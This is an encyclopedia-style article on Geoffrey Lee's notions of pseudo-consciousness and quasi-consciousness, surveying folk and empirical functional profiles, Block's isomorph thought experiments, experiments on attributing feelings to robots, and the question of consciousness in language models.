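# Pseudo-consciousness and quasi-consciousness: can an unconscious being have something as significant as consciousness?

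## What pseudo-conscious and quasi-conscious mean

Pseudo-consciousness and quasi-consciousness are terms in the philosophy of mind for beings whose inner states play the role that conscious experience plays in humans. Geoffrey Lee introduced them in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012) to ask whether a being that feels nothing could still have something as significant as consciousness. For example, an alien that burns one of its limbs might enter an inner state that makes it pull the limb away, drop whatever else it was doing, nurse the wound and avoid fire from then on. In a human, pain causes all of this behavior. But the alien has nothing like neurons, and nobody knows whether it feels anything.

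Most people would say the answer matters a great deal. Lee discusses a passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a similar case. An insect or an extraterrestrial wriggles after what looks like an injury, and we already know every fact about its behaviour and neurophysiology. Parfit thought it was still a real question whether the creature was unconscious or in great pain. He could not believe that these might be two descriptions of the same situation. Lee argues that if consciousness is fundamentally a complex material property, Parfit was mistaken. Lee later published a version of the essay in *Blockheads!* (2019), a collection on the philosopher Ned Block, who wrote a reply to it.

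### Consciousness, functional role and zombies

"Consciousness" in this dispute means *phenomenal consciousness*, not wakefulness or self-awareness. A creature or state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature or to be in that state. Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines the idea through examples. Experiences include the swarm of colours a person sees when pressing both palms against closed eyes for several seconds, a tune in the head, a fright on the road, a craving for dessert and a bad dream. Fingernail growth is not an experience, nor is a standing plan to stop for lunch at 11:45 while one is thinking about something else. A picture shown for a few milliseconds before another display masks it can affect what a person does later without producing a visual experience. Phenomenal consciousness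 is the most obvious thing that the experiences share and the other examples lack.

Schwitzgebel declines to define consciousness by what it does, because philosophers disagree too much about what it does, or whether it does anything. The dispute over Lee's alien needs a definition that leaves the function of consciousness open, because if "conscious" meant "in a state that performs the relevant function", the alien would be conscious by definition.

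A state's *functional role* consists of its causes and effects. The role of pain includes being caused by injury, seizing attention, and producing worry, a wish for relief, flinching and crying out. This role doesn't depend on what the state is physically made of. Just as a plastic pump can do a heart's job of pumping blood, a creature without neurons could have a state with the same role as pain.

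In philosophy, a *zombie* is a creature that lacks consciousness but is otherwise as much like a conscious creature as possible. Philosophers disagree about how close that likeness can be. In the best-known version, the zombie is an exact physical copy of a person but has no experience at all. Lee's question requires only a functional zombie, a creature that shares the functional role but may differ from us in every other way. Someone can believe that a functional zombie is possible and still find the idea of an exact physical copy without experience absurd.

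### Two views of what consciousness is

*Reductive materialism* is the view that consciousness is a complex physical or functional property that a complete theory could define without mental vocabulary. Lee supposes, for the sake of argument, that consciousness involves neurons across the brain firing in step about 40 times a second, and that this firing combines information from separate cognitive systems. A reductive materialist would then say that having experience just is having that sort of firing. This could be true even if we couldn't work it out by reflecting on the word "conscious", just as we can't work out water's chemistry by reflecting on the word "water".

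An exact physical copy of a person would have the same neural firing and therefore the same experience, so the materialist rules out the particle-for-particle zombie. But the alien might combine its information by quite different means, in which case, on this supposition, it has a state with a similar role and is not conscious.

*Property dualism* is the view that consciousness is a fundamental property, distinct from the physical properties of the brain. A dualist could grant that human pain and the alien's state have the same function, but add that the human has this fundamental property and the alien may lack it. Lee accepts that if dualism is true, consciousness is significant in at least one obvious sense. He stresses that his own argument is conditional on reductive materialism.

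### Three kinds of significance

"Significant" could mean several things, and Lee separates a descriptive, an epistemic and a moral sense.

The *descriptive significance* of a property is how deep a division in nature it marks. Being gold marks a fairly deep division, since samples of gold resemble each other in ways that explain a good deal about them. Being jade marks a shallower one, because the word covers two different minerals, and being for sale on a certain street marks hardly any. To many people, the division between creatures with experience and everything else seems as deep as any. Lee cites the philosopher Galen Strawson, who suggested that no theoretical distinction is more important.

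*Epistemic significance* concerns what a property contributes to knowledge and justification. When a woman sees a cup on the table, her visual experience gives her a reason to believe that the cup is there. She also seems to know about her headache in an intimate way, unlike how she knows about the state of her liver.

*Moral significance* concerns value and moral standing. Surgeons use anaesthetics because pain is bad for the person who feels it. To most people, a creature with no experience seems to lack something it would need to be owed respect for its own sake.

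A state could conceivably mark as deep a division in nature as consciousness does and still contribute nothing to anyone's welfare. So the phrase "as significant as consciousness" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Lee's 2012 draft argues only for descriptive significance. He begins there because people ordinarily think that a zombie's "pain" isn't bad, and that this is because it is nothing like real pain, so that a difference in nature explains the difference in badness. The draft leaves aside whether an alien without experience could matter morally.

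### The definitions, step by step

Lee calls a state *consciousness-like* if its functional role is similar to the role that consciousness has in humans, whatever role consciousness may have in other animals. Judging similarity requires a list of features to compare. Lee notes that the list could come from common sense or from empirical research, and that it could include only the features that any conscious being must have or also those that human consciousness merely happens to have. He leaves both choices open.

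A being is *pseudo-conscious* if it is in a consciousness-like state, whether or not it has experience and however much the state matters. The prefix is a little unfortunate because it suggests that the consciousness is fake. Ordinary humans are pseudo-conscious, since human consciousness has the role that human consciousness has. The burned alien is pseudo-conscious too, provided the rest of its mental life matches ours about as well as its response to burns does.

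A being is *quasi-conscious* if it has a consciousness-like state that is also as significant as consciousness. Ordinary humans trivially meet this definition too, because consciousness is as significant as itself. Whether the alien meets it is disputed. There are several kinds of quasi-consciousness because there are several kinds of significance, so the alien might be descriptively quasi-conscious but not morally so.

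The same pattern yields terms for single states. A state is *pain-like* if its role is similar to that of pain in humans, and *quasi-pain* if it is also as significant as pain. Terms like "quasi-visual experience" work the same way. The alien's state after the burn is pain-like more or less by stipulation. Calling it quasi-pain in the moral sense is a much bolder claim, because it means that the state is about as bad as a comparable human pain. Anyone who believed this would have as much reason to find an anaesthetic (or whatever switches the state off) for the alien as for a burned human.

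We can ask three yes-or-no questions about a being: whether it is conscious, whether it is pseudo-conscious and whether it is quasi-conscious. The table covers all eight combinations of answers, with the kind of significance held fixed.

| Conscious | Pseudo-conscious | Quasi-conscious | Consistent with the definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: ordinary humans |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only if something other than the being's consciousness plays the human role |
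| Yes | No | No | Depends on how one reads "role" |
| **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes, but whether such a being is possible is the disputed question** |
| No | Yes | No | Yes: the alien, if it feels nothing and its state matters less than consciousness |
| No | No | No | Yes: a stone |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | No: a quasi-conscious being is pseudo-conscious by definition |

The last row covers two combinations. It also implies that a state that mattered enormously but worked nothing like human consciousness would not make a creature quasi-conscious, because the term covers only states that play a similar role.

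Only a rather contrived creature fits the second row. If a conscious being is pseudo-conscious, its consciousness-like state is normally its consciousness, so it is automatically quasi-conscious. The exception would be a being whose experience has some unfamiliar function, while a separate, unfelt and less significant state has the function that experience has in us. Nobody in the debate relies on such a case.

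### The common-sense thesis

Common sense, as Lee reads it, leaves the disputed row of the table empty. It holds that, necessarily, the quasi-conscious beings and the conscious beings are the same beings. This amounts to two claims:

- Necessarily, whatever is quasi-conscious is conscious.
- Necessarily, whatever is conscious is quasi-conscious.

Lee's deflationary pluralism is the view that a being can be quasi-conscious without being conscious. The opposing claim, that quasi-conscious beings are necessarily conscious, is strong because even a merely possible exception would refute it. A survey of the galaxy that found no quasi-conscious but unconscious aliens would therefore not establish it.

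There are two ways to defend the common-sense claim. One is to grant that an unconscious being might have a state with the same functional role as consciousness, but insist that this state would always be less significant. The other is to say that any being with a state in that role is conscious, so there are no unconscious candidates. Lee discusses the second defence in a note. If consciousness is a category broad enough to include every consciousness-like state of equal significance, then being quasi-conscious does require being conscious, and the common-sense claim is literally true. He doubts that much of its spirit survives. An impartial observer who compared us with an alien that resembled us only in its broad functional organisation would probably not regard the shared properties as vastly more significant than the ones that differ.

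### Conscious beings without the human role

The other claim, that conscious beings must be quasi-conscious, needs a defence. A conscious being does have something as significant as consciousness, but to be quasi-conscious it must also be pseudo-conscious, and it might not be if its states work differently from ours.

Some medical patients may be conscious without being pseudo-conscious. Phillips (2022), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, discusses several possible cases from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's contribution to that volume. Some patients wake during surgery under general anaesthesia and feel pain, yet cannot move or cry out. People with total locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot control any muscle. Phillips points out that although such people lack most of pain's outward effects, the inner effects remain, and that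 pain one can do nothing to stop may well have wide-ranging and traumatic ones. That is surely enough similarity for the patient to count as pseudo-conscious. McLaughlin answers that in other cases the inner effects are sparse too, for instance in a newborn whose autonomic system has shut down entirely. Phillips doubts that anyone has firm intuitions about what such an infant experiences. This seems right, since we become less sure that an experience is still there as more of its usual role disappears.

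Lee, following McLaughlin, observes that people are instinctively confident that a healthy baby is conscious, although its mind is not functionally organised like an adult's. He also describes approvingly a view on which a baby and an android could both be quasi-conscious because each resembles a human adult in a different way. So the similarity that makes a state consciousness-like should be fairly loose.

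Still, "necessarily" covers every conscious creature that could exist, including one whose experience is connected to the rest of its mind in a way wholly unlike ours. Whether the definitions count that creature as quasi-conscious depends on what is on the list of features, and Lee leaves that open. If the list contains only features that every conscious being must have, then every conscious being is pseudo-conscious, and the creature is quasi-conscious, as we would expect. But the list may then be very short, perhaps so short that a great many simple systems satisfy it. If the list also includes features that human consciousness merely happens to have, the creature may not be pseudo-conscious, and so may not be quasi-conscious, even though it is conscious.

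Phillips describes a way to handle some of these cases, using an idea of Sydney Shoemaker's that Block also uses. The idea is to judge a mind by the role its states would play if its brain, unchanged on the inside, were part of an ordinary member of a familiar kind, such as a healthy adult human. The pain of the patient on the operating table passes this test because it would produce flinching in a body that could flinch. The test doesn't help with a creature whose whole inner organisation is foreign, because no ordinary human body could work normally with its brain.

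A conscious creature might not count as "quasi-conscious" only because its experience plays an unfamiliar role. This is best treated as a quirk of the terminology, since it is no evidence that the creature's experience matters less than ours. The main dispute is about the opposite case, a being that has no experience but has something else that plays the familiar role.

### Other uses of the same words

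Other writers use both prefixes for different ideas. The use most likely to cause confusion comes from work on artificial intelligence. Prestes (2026), in *Pseudo-Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, calls an artificial system pseudo-conscious when it shows an organised set of the functions that go with consciousness, along with signs of a mind that people readily notice, while the case for real experience is missing, unsettled or beside the point. His five conditions are that the system integrates information of different kinds, corrects its own output, carries skills from one domain to another, behaves as if it had goals, and keeps a recognisable character across tasks.

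Prestes's notion, like Lee's, leaves open whether the system is conscious. But Lee's term can apply to any being, and an ordinary human is the clearest example. Prestes sorts artificial systems into three categories and separates those with a plausible claim to consciousness from the pseudo-conscious ones. New evidence could therefore move a system out of his pseudo-conscious category even if nothing inside the system had changed, which cannot happen under Lee's definition. Prestes also includes users' reactions in the concept because he wants it to guide institutions that deploy chatbots as tutors, companions or therapists.

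His usage has also changed. *Pseudo-Consciousness in AI* (Prestes 2025) defines pseudo-conscious systems as lacking subjective awareness. The official definition in the 2026 version leaves open whether there is a subject, but the condition about goals is still called "intentionality simulation without subjectivity".

Defenders of integrated information theory use "pseudo-consciousness" more as a criticism. They start from experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues contrast this with the more common approach, which starts from computation and function. According to Prestes, they argue that an explanation of what a mind does can at best account for pseudo-consciousness, because it leaves out the presence of a subject. This usage contrasts pseudo-consciousness with real consciousness, whereas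 Lee's allows the same being to have both.

"Quasi-" also has other uses. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain that these are behavioural notions, so whether a system has them depends on how it behaves. In Lee's sense of the prefix, a quasi-belief would be a state that plays the role of belief and is as significant as belief, which is a much stronger requirement for a language model to meet. Keith Frankish uses "quasi-phenomenal" in another sense, for real states that people mistake for phenomenal consciousness.

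Another related concept is the "consciousness mimic" from Schwitzgebel and Pober's *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. A mimic is an entity designed to copy the superficial features that people associate with consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that aliens with sophisticated behaviour are conscious, but they withdraw that presumption for mimics. Whether something is a mimic depends on how it came to have its features, while whether it is pseudo-conscious depends on what its inner states do. An alien that evolved without copying anyone could be pseudo-conscious without being a mimic. A machine that copied only the way humans talk about their feelings could be a mimic without having any consciousness-like state.

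## Folk and empirical functional profiles

To decide whether the burned alien or a newborn baby is pseudo-conscious, we need a description of what consciousness does in humans. Everyday knowledge of the mind and scientific psychology give different descriptions, and a being can fit one but not the other. Two philosophers who agree that a robot "functions like us" may therefore disagree about almost all of its internal workings.

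### The folk profile

The *folk profile* is the set of causes and effects that common sense associates with mental states. Injury causes pain, and pain makes people moan and protect the injured part. Someone who looks at a cup in good light usually comes to believe that a cup is there. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge tends to go to the fridge. Philosophers call such truisms *platitudes*. David Lewis, who based a theory of mind on them, counted something as a platitude only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

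A single platitude rarely picks out a single state, since fear makes people cry out too. The platitudes have to work together, and Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (first published in 1978), shows how with a toy theory of pain. In this theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes the person say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. We then replace the words "pain" and "worry" with the variables F₁ and F₂. A creature *x* is in pain if and only if there are two states F₁ and F₂ such that:

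- skin damage causes F₁;
- F₁ causes F₂ and the sound "ouch";
- F₂ causes brow wrinkling; and
- *x* is in F₁.

The definition still mentions skin, brows and sounds, but it contains no word for a mental state. The same step works for a theory T of any size. If T describes how mental states S₁ … Sₙ relate to inputs I₁ … Iₖ and outputs O₁ … Oₘ, then T(S₁ … Sₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ) becomes ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ). Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. A creature has the folk profile if the Ramsey sentence of common-sense psychology is true of it, that is, if it has some set of states, whatever they are made of, with the right causal relations to one another, to what happens to the creature and to what it does.

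Block notes that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states that satisfy the toy definition. The machine would feel no pain. It would also fall far short of the real folk profile, because people know much more about pain than the toy theory includes.

Matching our behaviour is not enough for the folk profile either. In the *Introduction* to *Blockheads!*, Pautz and Stoljar quote the example behind the book's title, a machine that holds a recording of every sensible conversation that could take place in the time available. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine could chat sensibly about anything, but nothing inside it functions as a belief or a desire.

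The folk profile is sometimes too coarse to distinguish experiences. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin at once, but Block observes that there are no platitudes about its typical causes or effects, so we cannot use common sense to distinguish two such tastes by their roles. Some platitudes are also false. Lewis suggested that a state need fit only most of them, but Block replies that two different states might then fit the same majority. For Lee's purposes, this means that "pain-like" has a fairly clear folk meaning, while "like the taste of tannin" has hardly any.

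### The empirical profile

The *empirical profile* is the set of functional features that research finds to accompany consciousness in humans. In Lee's sketch of such a profile, fairly independent perceptual systems process sensory input, and a selective mechanism passes some of the results to a short-term memory store. From there the information can enter long-term memory or other processing that leads to action. For example, a guest at a party hears a dozen conversations at once, but if she is listening to someone read out a phone number, she retains the number and little else. She can hold it in mind for a few seconds, long enough to memorise it, compare it with a number she knows or dial it.

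Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, gives the Weber-Fechner law as a simple example of a fact that belongs to psychology and not to common sense. The law says that the more intense a stimulus is, the larger a change has to be for us to notice it. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of roughly 20 grams when the weight is a kilogram. A creature could moan whenever we would and still not obey this law.

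Folk and empirical profiles can also differ in where they put the boundary of the mind. Platitudes connect mental states with things that anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and moving limbs. Psychologists may instead count signals in the sensory and motor nerves as the inputs and outputs. Block imagines a future in which technicians remove people's brains for cleaning while radio links keep each brain in control of its body. Suppose an accident destroys one of the bodies during the cleaning. If the brain still receives signals from sense organs, it may think and feel much as before, although its states no longer lead to any behaviour. It has lost much of its folk profile but could keep its empirical profile, because it could go on sending the right motor signals.

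### Necessary and accompanying features

Lee's other choice also applies to both profiles. A profile can list only what every conscious being must have, or it can also include what merely accompanies consciousness in humans. Moaning is a folk feature that a conscious being can lack, as the patients who wake during surgery show. The Weber-Fechner law is probably an empirical example, since a creature that noticed equal differences equally well at every intensity could presumably still be conscious.

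Necessary features are harder to find. Some philosophers believe that the platitudes about pain are part of what the word "pain" means, which would make many of them necessary. Block replies that even if we can define each mental word using other mental words, it doesn't follow that we can define any of them without mental words. As a deliberately bad example, he defines pain as the cause of worry and worry as the effect of pain. Even someone who accepted these definitions would not have to agree that pain is simply the cause of something or other.

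It is also hard to identify necessary features through research. If psychologists found that conscious perception in humans always involves a short-term store, that would only be a correlation in one species. Block points out that the science of consciousness has to start from us and from animals with similar nervous systems. It's unclear how scientists could extend their results to physically different creatures without already knowing whether those creatures are conscious. Listing only the strictly necessary features therefore requires a theory of consciousness first. Researchers could start now if they also included features that merely accompany consciousness, but they may end up measuring how similar a being is to humans.

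### Block's isomorphs and Commander Data

Block drew almost the same distinction between profiles long before Lee. A *functional isomorph* of a human is a system whose states have the same pattern of causal relations as ours. Phillips explains that the isomorph is *superficial* if the shared pattern covers only the relations in folk psychology and whatever follows from them, and *psychofunctional* if it covers everything in a complete scientific psychology.

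A superficial isomorph has the folk profile, and a psychofunctional isomorph has the empirical profile in its most demanding form. Lee's *empirical duplicate* needs only the broad architecture that researchers associate with consciousness, so it could differ from us in many details that a complete psychology would include.

Block used the distinction against *functionalism*, the view that mental states are just states with certain functional roles. He argued that functionalists who rely on common sense are too liberal, because they attribute minds to things that have none. Those who rely on human psychology risk being chauvinists, who deny minds to creatures that merely work differently. Choosing a list for pseudo-consciousness involves a milder version of this trade-off. A permissive list does little harm, since calling a being pseudo-conscious doesn't imply that it is conscious. But a list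 that included every quirk of human memory would exclude intelligent aliens before anyone had considered how much their states matter.

Commander Data is the standard example of a superficial isomorph. The original is an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether a scientist may switch him off and take him apart without knowing how to put him back together. Block ignores the television character's superior reasoning and weaker emotions, and lays down his own conditions:

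- Data has the folk profile, and resembles us in nothing further except what the folk profile guarantees.
- The mechanisms behind his versions of our conscious states have nothing in common with our brain mechanisms, except what both share with mindless objects like toasters. They might be silicon chips.
- No part of him that is crucial to his organisation is itself a functional isomorph of a person.

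The last two conditions exclude ways of building him that would give us a special reason to doubt his consciousness. Suppose the state behind an isomorph's "pain" turned out to be the same neural state that regulates the pituitary gland in humans. That state occurs in us without being felt, so the discovery would weaken the case for thinking that the isomorph feels pain. Silicon chips have no such unconscious counterpart in the human brain.

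Block claims only that we have no reason to think Data impossible, not that anyone could build him. He also leaves open which common-sense facts Data has to match. An android that matched only the most obvious ones would be cruder than one that also matched everything a perceptive novelist knows about jealousy.

### The homunculus head

Block's other well-known case is a body with a head full of little men. It relies on a *machine table*, which Block introduces with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke, and a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin moves the machine back to the first state. The table leaves out gears and wires, so anything that follows its four rules counts as such a machine.

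Now suppose that a vastly longer table describes you. Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head with little men inside. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights in the head, and buttons activate the nerves that run to the muscles. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state. Each man follows one rule. For example, when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Each job takes very little intelligence, but together the men make the body respond as yours would. In a second version, the billion people of China do the men's work for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio, and satellites display the current state.

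If the table the men follow covers only common-sense knowledge about you, the head is a superficial isomorph, and what happens between the lights and the buttons may be nothing like human perception or memory. Block also describes a psychofunctional isomorph, a head in which the men carry out the basic operations of human psychology. One man produces items from a list, another compares each item with a stored representation, and so on, so that every psychological theory that is true of us is also true of the head.

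The ambiguity has caused trouble in the debate. Phillips complains that the philosopher Michael Tye, in his chapter of *Blockheads!*, never makes clear which head he means. Tye thinks it obvious that the head has no experience, because it is essentially like a large corporation. This comparison suits the superficial version, but Tye later matches the people one to one with neurons and has them reproduce the human visual system, which suggests the deeper version. Even if we are sure that a corporation feels nothing, we can't simply assume the same of a system that repeats the steps of human vision.

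Pautz and Stoljar explain that Block believes both Data and the China system have beliefs and desires, because the right functional organisation is enough for those. He does not accept the same argument for experience.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies both profiles to these examples, along with a human adult and a newborn. The homunculus head has two rows, one for each version.

| Being | Folk profile | Empirical profile | Brain made of neurons |
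|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | No | Unsettled | Yes |
| Commander Data | Yes, by stipulation | Only what the folk profile guarantees | No |
| Empirical duplicate without neurons | Not guaranteed | Yes, by stipulation | No |
| Homunculus head, common-sense version | Yes, by stipulation | Only what the folk profile guarantees | No |
| Homunculus head, psychological version | Yes, wherever the platitudes are true | Yes, by stipulation | No |

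The newborn is the only real being in the table whose status is in doubt. A newborn cries when something hurts, but the pain doesn't lead it to believe that it has a cut, to ask for help or to pretend that all is well, so it lacks most of the roles on the folk list. It perceives things and remembers a little of what it perceives, but its ability to select and hold information is immature. It might therefore fit an empirical profile as loose as Lee's sketch, but it would not fit a complete psychology of the human adult.

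The empirical duplicate may lack the folk profile for a different reason. Lee's architecture of perception, selection and short-term storage could belong to a creature that never worries or moans. If we gave the creature the rest of human psychology, it would also satisfy the platitudes, or at least the true ones.

Nearly everyone is more confident that a baby feels pain than that Data does, although Data, not the baby, has the folk profile. So people must be relying on something besides the folk profile, and an obvious candidate is what the two are made of.

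### Experiments on silicon robots

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) ran two experiments to find out whether people think that what a being is made of matters to whether it is conscious. They tested opinion on the strong claim that, given the laws of nature, two beings with exactly the same dispositions to behave must also be alike in consciousness.

Participants read about an invented Japanese company, Kymoto, that makes robot babies of steel and silicon so that teenagers can practise caring for an infant. The robots cry if someone pinches them, wrinkle their noses if a fly lands there and fill their nappies. A person could look after one for a whole day without realising it was a robot. The company has already built equally convincing robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

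The participants then considered pairs such as Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, her robot double. In one case, a bee stings both. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), that Jane-R feels pain and that Jane does. They answered similar questions about itching, warmth and pressure. Each participant gave 32 ratings, one for each of the four sensations in both members of four pairs, each pair representing a different kind of creature.

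The first study recruited 100 people online and kept the 81 who passed the comprehension questions. These participants were much less willing to attribute sensations to the robots than to the organisms. The effect was very large: the contrast between robot and organism accounted for about three quarters of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.757). Participants even attributed sensations more readily to a real Venus flytrap than to a robot baby. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people see the plant as made of material more like ours, though they add that this needs testing.

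The second study recruited 200 people, kept 170 and added a short test of whether someone checks an intuitive answer before giving it. Participants who passed the test were generally less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, though the difference was small (partial eta squared = 0.017). It therefore seems unlikely that people deny feelings to robots only because they answer without thinking.

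These experiments are weaker evidence about Data than they may appear. The robots copied babies, animals and plants rather than human adults, and they copied only behaviour. Participants weren't told that a robot baby has an inner state with the role of pain, so they could deny that Jane-R feels pain on the grounds that she lacks such a state. McLaughlin and Rose acknowledge that they did not test whether people think material matters once the folk organisation is the same.

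The robots in the story were also both silicon and commercial imitations, and either difference could have affected the ratings. Some participants may have discounted the crying because the company designed it to fool people. Those participants might not dismiss a silicon alien that nobody had designed. Participants also always rated the robot just before its living double, which may have sharpened the contrast. The results are good evidence that people do not treat behaviour as decisive, but weaker evidence that people think silicon can't feel, and they do not show whether it can.

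### An unsettled list

Nobody can yet write out the empirical profile in full, because researchers disagree about what accompanies consciousness even in humans. Lee's sketch fits well with *global workspace theory*, according to which information becomes conscious when it enters a system of limited capacity that broadcasts it to many others, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Defenders of *integrated information theory* think that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. If they are right, two machines could run the same program and differ in consciousness because of their hardware, and any list of functional features would leave out the most important one.

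In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that included supporters of both workspace theory and integrated information theory, published a direct test of the two in *Nature*, using predictions both sides had agreed on in advance. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they viewed pictures shown for different lengths of time. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly absent, and frontal areas carried information about only some aspects of the pictures. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for as long as a picture was shown. The researchers didn't find this synchrony, although activity in some of those areas tracked how long the picture was there.

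The results supported parts of both theories and seriously challenged both. But the predictions were about where and when activity occurs in a human brain. An alien could broadcast information throughout its mind without having a cortex, and this kind of experiment can't show whether the broadcasting or the cortex matters for consciousness.

Other researchers draw on several theories at once. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of fourteen *indicator properties* for judging AI systems, and returned to the approach in a 2025 article. The list includes feedback loops in perception, a workspace with limited capacity, a mechanism that separates reliable perceptions from noise, and the flexible pursuit of goals. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel reports the team's conclusion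 that, on a wide range of mainstream views, there are no obvious technological barriers to building a conscious AI.

This list is the closest thing we have to a usable empirical profile, but it has two limitations. Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, so they left out integrated information theory. The list also combines rival theories, so no single theorist has to accept all of it. A global workspace theorist, for example, may regard most of the other indicators as irrelevant.

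*Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* argues that a general theory is unattainable and that researchers should instead collect many different markers of consciousness, which they can apply to animals and AI systems without such a theory. If this is right, there may never be a single agreed empirical profile, and a being could be pseudo-conscious on one reasonable list of markers and not on another. A complete psychofunctional isomorph would avoid most of this disagreement because it would have every functional feature of human psychology, but such beings exist only in thought experiments.

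### Language models

Current language models match much of the folk profile in conversation. They state beliefs, revise them in response to reasons, express preferences and describe pain in the words that people use. Until recently, this part of the profile looked hardest to reproduce. In 2018 McLaughlin and Rose thought that even a research team that believed behaviour is enough for consciousness would be foolish to start by trying to reproduce an adult human, because human speech was too complex, and they recommended starting with something more like a koala.

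But language models learned to talk this way from human text, in which people in pain write that it hurts and that they want it to stop. A system that learns to continue human text will produce such sentences whether or not any of its states plays the role of pain. Block similarly argued that the homunculus head's screams and winces are poor evidence that it is in pain, because the best explanation of them is that someone designed it to imitate us. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, applies the mimicry argument he developed with Pober to current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

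Because language models imitate human writing, their conversation is weaker evidence of inner states, but the imitation isn't evidence that they lack those states. A model might have acquired states that work somewhat like beliefs, or even like pain, because they helped it predict what people write. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model for such states and trace their causes and effects.

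## The view that nothing unconscious matters as much as consciousness

If researchers found a state with the role of pain inside a language model or an alien, they would have shown that the being has a pain-like state, but not that the state matters. Many philosophers think that a state nobody feels cannot matter nearly as much as pain does, however closely its role matches that of pain. On their view, an unconscious being may be pseudo-conscious, but it is never quasi-conscious.

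### A line through the whole of reality

Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, divides the world into beings that have experience, or are at least equipped to have it, and everything else. He writes that this is arguably "the most important theoretical line" anyone could draw. He grants that a biologist can study animal behavior without asking which animals have experience. But he thinks the line still matters, because so much of the philosophy of mind depends on it, because science cannot explain how or why it exists, and because it has supreme moral importance.

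Some of the things that minds do can happen without experience. A box with a round hole and a square hole can sort discs from square tiles, and so can we. Strawson thinks we call this a mental ability in our own case but not in the box's mainly because we assume that the box has no experience. He also imagines a creature with a natural form of *blindsight*, the condition in which people with certain brain injuries respond to things they don't consciously see. The creature sorts shapes by their reflected light, using processes like those that still work in blindsighted people, but it has no experience of any kind, so on Strawson's definition it has no mental properties.

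Strawson believes that the line between beings with experience and beings without it is sharp, even if we can't tell where it falls among amoebas, grubs and insects. Even the faintest experience is still experience, just as even the smallest number above zero is positive. But a sharp line need not be important, since the line between people above and below 180 centimetres is sharp too. Strawson acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument, when he treats experience as crucial. He assumes throughout that every being with a mind is physical, so his position shows that a materialist can feel the force of this intuition, but it offers little to persuade anyone who doesn't already share it.

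### Pain and empty questions

Parfit's remark about the wriggling insect is striking because he was willing to dismiss similar questions about personal identity. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines operations in which surgeons replace varying proportions of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit, and if they replace them all, some would say that person is only a replica. Parfit thinks that for some of the operations in between, "Will that person be me?" is an *empty question*, meaning that we could know the full truth about what happens without answering it. He compares this to knowing that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learning that they make up a copse, which teaches us something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the trees.

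Yet Parfit denied that it could be an empty question whether a creature was "unconscious or in great pain". This is consistent with his view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. On this view, experiences help to make up a person as trees make up a copse. Parfit notes that someone who accepts this may still be a dualist, so pain need not consist in anything else. A reductive materialist, however, has to say that pain also consists in something else, such as neural activity, which makes it harder to see why the question about pain isn't empty as well.

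Even if Parfit was right, it doesn't follow that an unconscious state always matters less than pain. Whether a ring is gold or platinum is a real question, but gold does not mark a far deeper division in nature than platinum does. To conclude that unconscious states always matter less, we also have to assume that the difference between pain and its unconscious counterpart is enormous. Defenders of the view need to explain why it is, even though most people would readily assume it.

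### What dualism secures

Property dualism offers one reason to think that nothing unconscious matters as much as consciousness. Philosophers call a property *natural* to the degree that it marks an objective similarity between things, and mass and electric charge are among the most natural. If dualism is true, consciousness is also among the most natural properties, and a complete inventory of the world would have to list it separately. An unconscious alien would then lack one of the world's basic properties, whereas on a materialist view it would only have the same basic constituents as we do in a different arrangement.

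This gives consciousness descriptive significance, as Lee accepts, but it doesn't automatically give it moral significance, just as an electron's charge doesn't give us obligations to the electron.

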